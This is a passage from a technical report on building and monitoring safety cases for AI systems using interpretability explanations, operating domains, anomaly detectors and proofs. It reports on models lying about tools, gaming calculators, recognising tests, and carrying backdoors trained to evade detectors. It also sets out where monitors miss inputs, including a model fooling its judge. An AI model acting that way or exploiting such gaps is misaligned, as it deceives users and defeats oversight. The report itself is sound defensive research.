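where $D$ measures the size of a difference and $C$, the certification set, contains every input that the model might conceivably receive. For a medical model, $C$ might include a body temperature of 27°C, which is very unlikely but possible. If the training data covered only men, $C$ might include women as well. How often an input occurs doesn't matter, so an attacker can't worsen the result by repeating one.

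The reference could be a credit-scoring formula that lenders have used for decades, a simple model that experts have checked, or an earlier version that a regulator approved. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of danger, because the new model may have found a useful pattern that the reference lacks. For the investigation, the input that causes the deviation matters as much as the deviation's size.

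For some simple models, this maximum is easy to calculate exactly:

- A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, called leaves, and gives one answer for each. To compare two trees, it is enough to check every pair of leaves that overlap. With 100 leaves each, at most 10,000 comparisons cover all possible inputs.
- An additive model adds up one function per feature, so each term can be maximized separately. With 20 features that take ten values each, this requires looking at 200 values in place of $10^{20}$ combinations.

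Wei and colleagues leave methods tailored to neural networks to future work. A small explanation $E$ of a network doesn't close this gap. If $D$ behaves like a distance, then

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f, f_0) \;\le\; \max_{x \in C} D(f, E) + \max_{x \in C} D(E, f_0).$$

If $E$ and $f_0$ are decision trees, the last term is easy to compute. But the term before it is the worst disagreement between the network and its explanation, and no known method can compute that for a large language model over a large set of texts. Wei and colleagues warn of such a disagreement, in which an unusual input may look harmless according to an explanation and still cause serious trouble.

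If the set of inputs is small enough, a developer can test every one. Suppose users can request deletions only through a form with 20 folders, 50 file types and ten reasons. The developer can run all 10,000 possible requests with the random choice of words turned off. If the rule holds every time, the developer needs no statistics, and an attacker has no untested request to exploit. This works only if the software starts a fresh session for each request, because earlier messages would otherwise be part of the input.

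### Can a general-purpose model have an operating domain?

The idea of an operating domain comes largely from automated driving. The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as the type of road, the area and the time of day. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its risks properly without such limits. She proposes choosing one application, defining its operating domain, and assessing how likely and how severe each hazard would be within it.

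Even a carefully written operating domain may not match the conditions that affect the model's behavior. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, contrast neural networks with physical components, which engineers can build for a certain temperature range and where a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and it may fail under conditions that no human would think to list. In one example, an image model mistakes street art on a building for a bus.

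The same problem arises with the name circuit in GPT-2. The obvious description of its operating domain is "sentences in which one person gives something to another", but this includes the sentences about a kiss or a necklace, on which the circuit did especially badly.

Ryan and McDermid propose testing the model itself to find out where it works and comparing the result with the written domain. Where the two differ, engineers would first look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only if the gap was serious and they had no better remedy, since retraining can move the boundaries again. Translating what affects the model's behavior into terms a safety engineer can use is hard, and Ryan and McDermid aren't sure it is feasible.

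Long (2026), a PhD student among the safety researchers at the University of York, is more pessimistic. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, he argues that it isn't clear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether they would work, because even the first steps raise unsolved scientific questions. He thinks these questions belong to agent foundations, a field that studies the basic theory of goals and agency.

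Safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then specify the environment outside it. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks unaddressed, while one that is too wide makes the designer responsible for things nobody can control. A coding agent that writes and installs its own tools makes this difficult because the boundary may move while the agent is working. The agent's actions also produce much of its later input, so a developer can't specify the environment in advance the way a railway can specify its track. Long adds that safety arguments usually concern intended use. Developers of a public chatbot, however, have to expect attacks every day.

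Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), also from York, take nearly the opposite position in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They think many established methods transfer to the most capable AI systems, although they expect quantitative ones to struggle. Their main complaint is that AI researchers write safety cases as a justification at deployment. In other industries, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. Engineers also maintain a hazard log, a running list of known hazards and what they have done about each.

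Feakins and colleagues have a good point about inputs. The first version of the operating domain doesn't have to be perfect if the developer revises it as use changes and logs each kind of input on which an explanation has failed. But this works only for failures that somebody notices and that do limited damage. A single catastrophic failure outside the listed conditions would leave no time to revise the domain.

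A safety case probably can't define a useful operating domain for a model that anyone can use for anything, but it can define one for a particular explanation in a particular product. The claim about file deletions has to cover only sessions in which the agent is about to delete a file, and software can check how long a session has lasted and which tools are available. Ryan and McDermid's objection still applies within those limits, so the claim needs random tests as well as a description of its domain.

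Building the operating domain from data reduces the reliance on human categories. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes placing a mathematical function around each recorded sample, so that the samples together define the conditions in which the system should work. This can capture dependencies between conditions that an engineer would overlook. But someone still has to choose which quantities to record, and the network may process two inputs very differently even when those quantities are similar.

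Both bounds depend on how often each condition occurs, so a list of conditions is also not enough to calculate either one. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the operating domain. His main example is a train that must detect obstacles on the track. Engineers specify how common each weather condition, type of track and type of obstacle is, and how these depend on one another. An algorithm then completes the distribution and draws test cases from it.

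Dependencies between properties of the inputs can matter a great deal. Suppose 10% of an agent's sessions are long, 20% involve web access, and the explanation fails only on long sessions with web access. Unless we also know how often the two occur together, we can tell only that the explanation fails on somewhere between 0% and 10% of all sessions.

### Estimating the deployment distribution

A company with millions of recorded conversations can sample from them instead of modeling the distribution of inputs by hand. In Deployment Simulation, the OpenAI method behind the forecast for calculator hacking, a new model answers messages from its predecessor's conversations. Williams and colleagues search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. They also use a fixed grading procedure to measure how often each known kind occurs, and these rates are their forecast. After the release, they apply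 the same procedure to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues measured misbehavior, but a developer could test an explanation in the same way, by comparing its predictions with the simulated replies. The tested distribution would then be close to recent use, so $r$ would stay near 1 as long as use doesn't change much.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers revised these forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes.

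| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very accurate, but the last two are wrong even about the direction of change. Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It was more useful for large changes, coming closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

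The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused problems in the past. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, while the usual tests correctly predicted seven.

Another advantage is that simulated conversations don't look like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. A claim based on simulated conversations is therefore less likely to describe only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

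Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model shouldn't be allowed to delete real files. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. They then asked another model to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones. When the simulating model had all the available aids, the judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. The claim about file deletions would need a simulation of this kind.

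The date of the sample also matters. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the standard instructions may explain part of this variation. Even so, it suggests that the February sample in the example could be out of date by summer without any new release. Williams and colleagues think more recent traffic would probably have improved their forecasts.

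Outside reviewers usually can't see such traffic. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A reviewer could use public conversations as a rough check on a developer's claim, at least for ordinary chat.

Deployment Simulation can't estimate $u$, the share of inputs outside the tested range, because it relies on old conversations. If a company launches an agent that can make payments, those conversations contain no payments, and simulating ten times as many of them won't help. A developer could measure what share of the traffic after each earlier launch had no counterpart before it. That would give a plausible range for $u$, but the next launch might bring a larger change than any previous one.

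### Confidence in the whole claim

The 95% in the claim about file deletions accounts only for random sampling error. Whoever approves the deployment also needs to know how likely the rest of the argument is to be sound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish a probability within a claim, such as a 0.1% failure rate, from the probability that the argument for the claim is correct.

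They examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent, the probability that all seven hold is $0.993^7$, or about 0.95. Adding up seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same answer. The researchers think such high confidence would be very hard to reach, particularly for judgments about the future, but that the requirement might be less severe if several different arguments supported the same claim.

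The 3% bound in the worked example also depends on about seven things:

- The sample wasn't unusually lucky.
- The developer really drew it at random.
- The simulated sessions behaved like real ones.
- The comparison between rule and agent was correct.
- The kinds of case were narrow enough.
- No kind will become more than 20 times as common.
- No more than 1% of cases will fall outside the tested range.

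Sampling error at 95% confidence uses up the whole 5% of permitted doubt. Reducing it to 0.7% takes only about 5,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. More tests would do little to reduce the other six sources of doubt. For example, it would be hard to be 99.3% sure that new uses will stay below 1% of cases for a year.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried estimating such probabilities with a panel of language models in place of human experts. This procedure has the advantage over private judgment that others can repeat it, but its estimates can still be wrong. The researchers found it difficult in general to establish numerical confidence, though trying to do so tended to improve the safety case.

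Developers can also make a weaker claim that they have better reason to believe. If they allow 5% of cases to fall outside the tested range, the bound on disagreement rises from 3% to 7%, but the assumption is much more likely to hold. They can measure that share after release, so the safety case no longer depends on a forecast of what users will do.

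## How can a developer tell in deployment that an explanation no longer holds?

A developer can tell most directly that an explanation no longer holds by continuing to compare it with the network on a random sample of deployment inputs. Where that is impractical or impossible, the developer can watch for unfamiliar inputs or for unusual activity inside the network. Current detectors of both kinds miss many inputs or raise many false alarms, so they are better at detecting an overall change than at picking out individual inputs.

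### Three things to watch

A developer can monitor whether the inputs have changed, whether the explanation still matches the network, and whether the network reaches its outputs by an unusual internal route. Each of these can happen without the others:

- **Only the inputs change.** A coding agent's users switch to another programming language. Nearly every input looks different, but the agent still asks before it deletes a file unless it created the file itself, so the rule holds.
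- **Only the explanation fails.** The rule has always been wrong about one type of file, which was too rare in testing to exceed the tolerance. When such a file turns up, the input is familiar and the agent handles it as it always has, but the rule makes the wrong prediction.
- **Only the route is unusual.** A model says yes when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. In all the trusted examples, it does so because it believes the first statement, but now it believes only the second. The question looks ordinary, and the rule "it says yes if it believes either statement" still works. The example is adapted from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal by the Alignment Research Center on how to elicit a model's latent knowledge (ELK).

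The second case concerns a single input. If the rate of disagreement rises across all inputs while the weights stay the same, the inputs must have changed, even if the developer's monitoring misses the change because it tracks the wrong properties.

If a model produces an output in an unusual way, that matters when the safety case depends on why the model behaves well, for example if an agent asks for permission only because it suspects a test. The unusual process alone doesn't undermine a claim about the model's outputs.

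### Comparing the explanation with the network

For a rule about outputs, this comparison needs no human judgment. Software can record who created each file and whether the agent asked before deleting it. Suppose the developer checks 3,000 random deletions a week and starts a review if the rule fails on ten or more. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the expected number of failures is three a week, and ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 17 years. If the rate rises to 0.5%, the first week's sample has about a 93% chance of triggering a review.

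Circuits take more work to check, because the developer has to run an ablation test on each sampled input. Probes and feature labels are the hardest to check. To check whether a deception probe still works, for example, the developer has to know whether the model was being deceptive, and there may be no way to tell without the probe.

Random samples also reveal failures only after the agent has acted, and they contain few rare inputs. The other methods are meant to address these two problems.

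### The Explanation Shift Detector

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, monitor how a model uses each part of its input. Their Explanation Shift Detector works in three steps:

1. For each input, compute Shapley values. These divide the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction among the input's features, such as age or occupation.
2. Do this for a set of familiar inputs and a set of new ones.
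3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of Shapley values apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means that it can't, and a higher one indicates a shift.

If the inputs change only in a feature that the model ignores, the Shapley values stay the same, so the detector correctly raises no alarm. The detector can also raise an alarm when the distribution of predictions hasn't changed. Suppose a model adds two numbers, where the first lies between 0 and 1 in training and the second between 1 and 2. In deployment, the two ranges swap. The sums have the same distribution as before, but the first number's contribution, measured against its training average, moves from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5.

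However, "it adds the two numbers" is still a perfect explanation in this example. The detector computes new Shapley values for every input and compares their distributions. It doesn't test whether a fixed explanation still predicts what the model does, so an alarm is a reason to run that test, not proof that the explanation has failed.

In an artificial dataset, Mougan and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two features. The detector's signal had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the shift. Comparing the distributions of predictions gave a correlation of 0.97, while testing each input feature separately missed the shift, with a correlation of 0.01. But when a previously unseen ethnic group appeared in US income data, testing each feature separately worked as well as the detector.

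The detector can also show which feature is responsible for a shift. For a model trained on 2014 data from California, place of birth was the most important feature behind the shift in the 2018 data from Puerto Rico. All of these experiments used tables of data, so whether the method would help with text is an open question. The method also can't predict whether a model's accuracy will fall.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

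Sparse autoencoders can help to recognize unfamiliar inputs as well as explain familiar ones. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one on each of several layers of an image classifier. For every class, they store the average feature activations of the training images. They then compare a new image's features with the average for the class that the network predicts:

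$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \cos\big(z_l(x),\, \mu_{\hat{c},l}\big),$$

where $L$ is the set of layers, $z_l(x)$ the image's features at layer $l$, and $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ the average for the predicted class $\hat{c}$. The cosine is 1 when the same features are active in the same proportions. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

With a vision transformer and a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of familiar images, the method missed an average of 26% of unfamiliar images across eight collections. It missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, but 84% of images in a collection designed to resemble the training classes.

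Karmacharya and colleagues also used a vision-language model to judge whether the labels of the most active features fit each image. The labels fit familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. This is direct evidence that feature labels become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, at least for this image model.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, deal with the inputs that resemble familiar ones.

 

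An input that is very different from the training data is easy to spot because it fails to activate most of the features typical of its predicted class. A slightly different input is harder to spot because it activates them much as a familiar input does. Shin and Kim therefore look at how strongly the class's features are active relative to one another. For each class, they take the 16 most active features and measure how far the new input is from the class average on each one, scaled by how much that feature normally varies within the class. If one feature normally varies by 0.1 and another by 1, a deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the score for the first and 0.09 for the second.

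Adding this signal to existing detectors takes almost no extra computation, and it improved the detection of similar-looking inputs for all 18 detectors on all seven image networks tested. But on the three main networks, even the best combination still missed about 61% of these inputs when it raised false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

Many shifts that matter for language models are probably of this subtle kind, such as ordinary requests in much longer sessions. Neither method has results for text. An explanation can also still hold on an unfamiliar input, so a developer would have to measure how often explanations fail on such inputs.

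### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC proposed looking for unusual reasons behind an output instead of unusual inputs. In its main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model predicts the same image for a different reason.

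Let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will be visible. On trusted inputs, $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and some explanation accounts for that variation. For a new input $x^*$, the system checks how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the same explanation accounts for, and raises an alarm if it accounts for little.

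People don't have to understand this explanation, so the approach might work even where no short explanation exists. Sharkey and colleagues caution that the approach requires better ways to divide a network into mechanisms. Current feature dictionaries show which features are active but not which mechanisms are.

Early tests used "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on new questions deviated from this pattern. The best versions of this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

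That result may depend heavily on the names. A detector that had seen only "Alice" could react to any prompt without that name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. Detection got worse or did not improve on nearly all tasks. No detector worked for every model and task. On tasks other than arithmetic, the detectors' average scores for Llama 3.1 8B were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports that methods based on mechanisms didn't consistently beat methods that use only activations.

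Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had much better results with a method that doesn't look at activations at all:

1. Make many small random changes to the network's weights.
2. After each change, measure how much worse the network does at reproducing its original answer, both on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs.
3. Calculate how strongly these losses correlate. If they rise and fall together, the new input probably relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. If not, raise an alarm.

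They tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input sets off. A backdoor has to rely largely on weights that ordinary answers don't depend on, or it would make those answers worse, which would reveal it. The table shows the AUROC for a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights.

| Trigger | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
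| A fixed phrase | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed phrase, with training to hide the backdoor from detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method did much worse on image models when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means a perfect defense, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. These scores used the best threshold for each case, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

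It is unclear how well this method would work for opaque regions. It might detect memorized answers, since these may rely on their own weights, as a backdoor does. But if the opaque behavior comes from the same heuristics that produce ordinary answers, the losses could correlate strongly and the method would not flag it. The method also needs trusted inputs on which the network is known to work normally, and far more computation than a single run of the network.

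### A million inputs a day

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the inputs it looks for are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 0.1% come from an opaque region, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Opaque region | Other inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
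| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only about 8% of the flags are right, and 100 opaque inputs a day still go unflagged. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 110 people working eight hours a day. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

This detector is far better than the ones for similar-looking images. The best combination from Shin and Kim misses 61% at a false alarm rate of 5%. With it, the system would raise about 50,000 flags a day, and only 390 would be correct.

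Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs little compute, then checking what it flags with their more compute-intensive method. If the second check kept 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, 855 correct and about 100 false flags would remain. The system would miss 145 opaque inputs a day instead of 100. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others. Functional attribution uses different information, so it may be less affected, but Keenan and colleagues leave measuring this to future work.

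Even without a second check, the flags help a developer find inputs from the opaque region, which are about 83 times as common among flagged inputs as in all traffic. A developer who reviewed 200 random flags would find about 17 of these inputs, but would need to review around 17,000 random inputs from all traffic to find that many.

### Watching the total

The same detector is much better at revealing a change in the overall mix of inputs. Let $s$ be the share of inputs it flags, $t$ the share of opaque inputs it catches and $f$ its false alarm rate. The share of inputs from the opaque region is then

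$$u = \frac{s - f}{t - f}.$$

In the example, this gives $(1.089\% - 1\%)/(90\% - 1\%) = 0.1\%$. If the share doubles to 0.2%, daily flags rise from 10,890 to 11,780. The daily count typically varies by only about 100 by chance, so the developer could notice the increase within a day, even though most of the flags are still wrong. The EleutherAI update likewise found that detection worked better on whole batches of inputs than on single inputs.

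But the total number of flags can also rise because the false alarm rate has risen. If that rate went from 1% to 1.09%, perhaps because users adopted a new programming language, the total would be almost the same as if the opaque share had doubled. Reviewing 200 random flags would help a developer tell which had happened. About 31 of the 200 would be correct if the opaque share had doubled, and about 15 if only the false alarm rate had risen.

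Monitoring for drift also can't reveal a problem that was there from the start. If 0.1% of inputs have come from the opaque region since release, the total doesn't change. And by the time a change shows up in the total, the system has already answered the inputs that caused it, and even one of them could have done serious damage.

### Responding to a breach

Once an explanation has failed, the developer has four main options. Which makes sense depends on whether the explanation is outdated or the region is opaque.

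| Response | Outdated explanation | Opaque region | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the input or hand it to a person | Useful for the time being | Suitable if a detector can recognize the inputs | Interrupted users and staff time |
| Restrict the use | Useful for the time being | Suitable if software can enforce the limit | Lost features |
| Find a new explanation | Best long-term solution | Unlikely to work | Research and new tests |
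| Withdraw the claim | Needed until a new explanation passes its tests | Needed unless the inputs can be kept out | The safety case needs other support |

False alarms make it expensive to decline inputs. Mallen and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on the relative costs of false alarms and misses. In the example, at an average cost of a dollar per declined input, declining all 10,890 is worthwhile only if the 900 opaque ones would otherwise cost more than about $12 each. An opaque input could easily cost more than that if the model is an agent that can delete a company's files, but perhaps not if it is a chatbot that recommends films.

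A developer can avoid these errors by restricting how the model is used, if software can measure the limit. Suppose the rule about file deletions starts to fail in sessions longer than two hours. The developer can end sessions at two hours, or have the software ask the user before every later deletion, regardless of the model's output. This is less convenient for customers, but it doesn't require a detector to recognize risky inputs.

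The developer usually won't know at first whether a short explanation exists for the new inputs, so it makes sense to restrict use immediately and then spend a fixed amount of time searching for one. The developer might find that in long sessions the agent also deletes without asking when the user has already approved a deletion in the same folder. In that case the old rule was only outdated, and the corrected rule needs its own random tests. Realigning a feature dictionary to the new inputs may take only seconds, but rechecking its labels takes longer. If the search finds nothing, the developer should treat the model as opaque on these inputs and keep the restriction.

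ARC also suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the input that caused the alarm. It acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown could be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge what the model should have done. Retraining changes the weights, so the developer would have to test all the other explanations again.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

These responses will happen reliably only if somebody is responsible for them. Feakins and colleagues describe how other industries use a tracking system, linked to the hazard log, to assign the work of reducing each hazard. Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard, and if they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when further reductions would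 cost grossly more than they are worth.

A developer could record in such a log that an explanation fails on long sessions, along with the session limit, the deadline for finding a new explanation and the person who accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues point to an old complaint about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody uses after approval. A safety case that relies on an explanation is especially likely to become shelf-ware, because the inputs can change while the system stays the same.

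For the claim about file deletions, the developer could agree in advance to review the safety case when any of these things happens:

- One of the conditions that end the claim's validity occurs, such as new weights or too many cases outside the tested range.
- The rule fails on ten or more of the 3,000 deletions in a weekly sample.
- The agent deletes a backup or does something similarly serious that the rule didn't predict, even once.
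- The detector catches fewer of the known unfamiliar inputs that the developer regularly feeds into it as a test.
- Six months pass without a review.

Testing the detector matters because a month without alerts can mean either that the inputs haven't changed or that the detector is broken. The fixed date is for failures that none of the monitoring can detect, and it gives the developer a regular occasion to look for new kinds of input by hand.

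## Can a model be shown safe where its behavior has no short description?

A developer can sometimes show that a model is safe without a short description of its behavior, because safety may depend on one property much simpler than the behavior itself. This is probably the best objection to worrying about opaque regions. But so far, such guarantees cover only simple limits on outputs, small neighborhoods of inputs, and tiny networks. Except for the limits on outputs, these guarantees hold only near particular inputs or for a stated input distribution, so a shift in inputs can still undermine them.

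### A controller with a built-in limit

Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a water tank. It reads 20 switches, which have about a million possible combinations, and it picks a power level for each combination as if from a random table. No short rule describes its choices. But its last step is

$$\text{power} = 10\ \text{kW} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is a number that the rest of the network computes. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so the power never exceeds 10 kW. This one-line proof covers every combination of switches, however often each one occurs.

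Showing that limited power keeps the tank safe requires a second argument. If the tank loses 0.2 kW for each degree it is warmer than the room, 10 kW can keep it at most 50 degrees warmer. In a room at 20°C, the water stays below 70°C. If someone then insulates the tank so that it loses half as much heat, the same power can boil the water, so the tank is no longer safe even though the proof about the network is still correct.

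Developers can put similar limits on language models. For example, the software around an agent can block every payment over $100, whatever the model outputs. It is much harder to guarantee that an agent doesn't deceive its user, because someone first has to define deception precisely. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests letting a second model make such judgments. For example, code could count as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains bugs. But the judge can be wrong, and a model smarter than its judge might learn to fool it.

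A simple property can also be hard to prove. Suppose the heater's network lacked the last step, but every entry in its table happened to be below 10 kW. The property would be just as simple, but proving it might require checking a million entries. With 200 switches, there would be about $10^{60}$ entries.

### Formal verification near a given sentence

Formal verification tools try to prove such properties from a network's weights. A common method is to calculate a range of possible values for each neuron, but these ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, and a third outputs their difference. The difference is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the ranges has to allow anything from −1 to 1. This excess width can grow from layer to layer until the result is useless.

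Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification to check sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They start with a sentence and define a region of activations meant to cover its variants, such as those in which synonyms replace some of the words. For a transcoder, they then look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove that

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the region},$$

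where MLP is the part of the layer that the transcoder imitates and TC is the transcoder. The norm is the largest difference in any single entry.

The gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with verification in mind reduced the provable limit by about 90%. Even so, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed, which is too few to help a safety auditor much. They attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a synonym replaced a single word.

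Within the region, it doesn't matter how often each variant occurs. But each proof covers one layer near one sentence, and Ladner and Althoff acknowledge the tools can't yet handle a whole model. They also built each layer's region from the activations of particular variants instead of tracing all possible variants through the network. A different request or a much longer session would fall outside the region.

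### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something about a whole network by using an explanation of how it works. Their proofs have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[f(l, M(t))] \ge b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ the correct answer and $M(t)$ the network's answer. The function $f$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so $b$ is a guaranteed accuracy on the input distribution $D$.

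Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but can take impossibly long, while setting the lower bound $b$ to 0 takes no work but is useless. An explanation of the network helps researchers find a useful bound without running every input, because it suggests which calculations they can skip. They write a program that computes $b$ from the weights and prove that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type, so a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false.

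The researchers tested this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attend more to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to most. Each increase of one, say from 40 to 41, multiplies the attention by about 3.4.

There are 16.8 million possible sequences. One proof checks only those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For any other sequence, the network is right if it is right on all the simpler sequences that can be made from the same numbers while keeping the largest and last. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. They group small numbers together and assume the worst case for each group.

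| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The averaging trick shows how understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose we want the minimum of $f(y) + g(y,z)$, where $f(y) = y$ and $g(y,z) = -y + z$, with $y$ between 0 and 10 and $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The true answer is −0.1. If we minimize the two functions separately, we get 0 and −10.1, and their sum is far too pessimistic because the two minimums use different values of $y$. But if we know that $g$ depends mostly on $y$, we can move its average over $z$, which is $-y$, into the first function. The minimums are then 0 and −0.1, which add up to the true answer.

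Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was small errors without apparent structure. An explanation leaves out parts of the network that barely matter, but a proof has to allow for the worst way these parts could combine. Suppose a network's answer is safe if the total error stays below 1, and the explanation leaves out 10,000 effects of size 0.001. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. In the worst case they add up to 10, so the proof fails even though the network works.

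In the experiment, the researchers simplified one part of the network and bounded the remaining error. With a tailored method for bounding the error, they could guarantee an accuracy of 63%. With a generic method, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, compact proofs would fail in those cases.

Later work has made the method more general, but it hasn't removed this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes earlier work on networks that perform group operations, a family of algebra problems, in which a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee at the same proof length. It then shows how to build proofs from a crosscoder, a feature dictionary shared by several layers, so that researchers no longer have to write a new proof for each model. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest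 possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can amplify an existing error and $e_l$ is the new error it adds. With $K_l = 3$ and $e_l = 0.01$, the limit after ten layers is about 295.

In the experiments, the guarantees were meaningful for single layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from several features affecting the same neuron. The researchers used a training penalty to raise the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for a different purpose, grading explanations by how good a guarantee they support and how short the proof is.

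Compact proofs also depend on the input distribution. Gross and colleagues treated all sequences as equally likely, and the crosscoder proofs concern the training data. A proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy allows errors on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. The networks' copying step is less reliable for numbers below about 7, and only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers. If a user's sequences all came from this group, the network could be wrong every time without contradicting the proof.

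A guarantee that a model makes no errors on any of a set of sequences would hold after deployment, however often each one appeared. But for texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have to cover about $10^{4,699}$ inputs.

### Heuristic estimators

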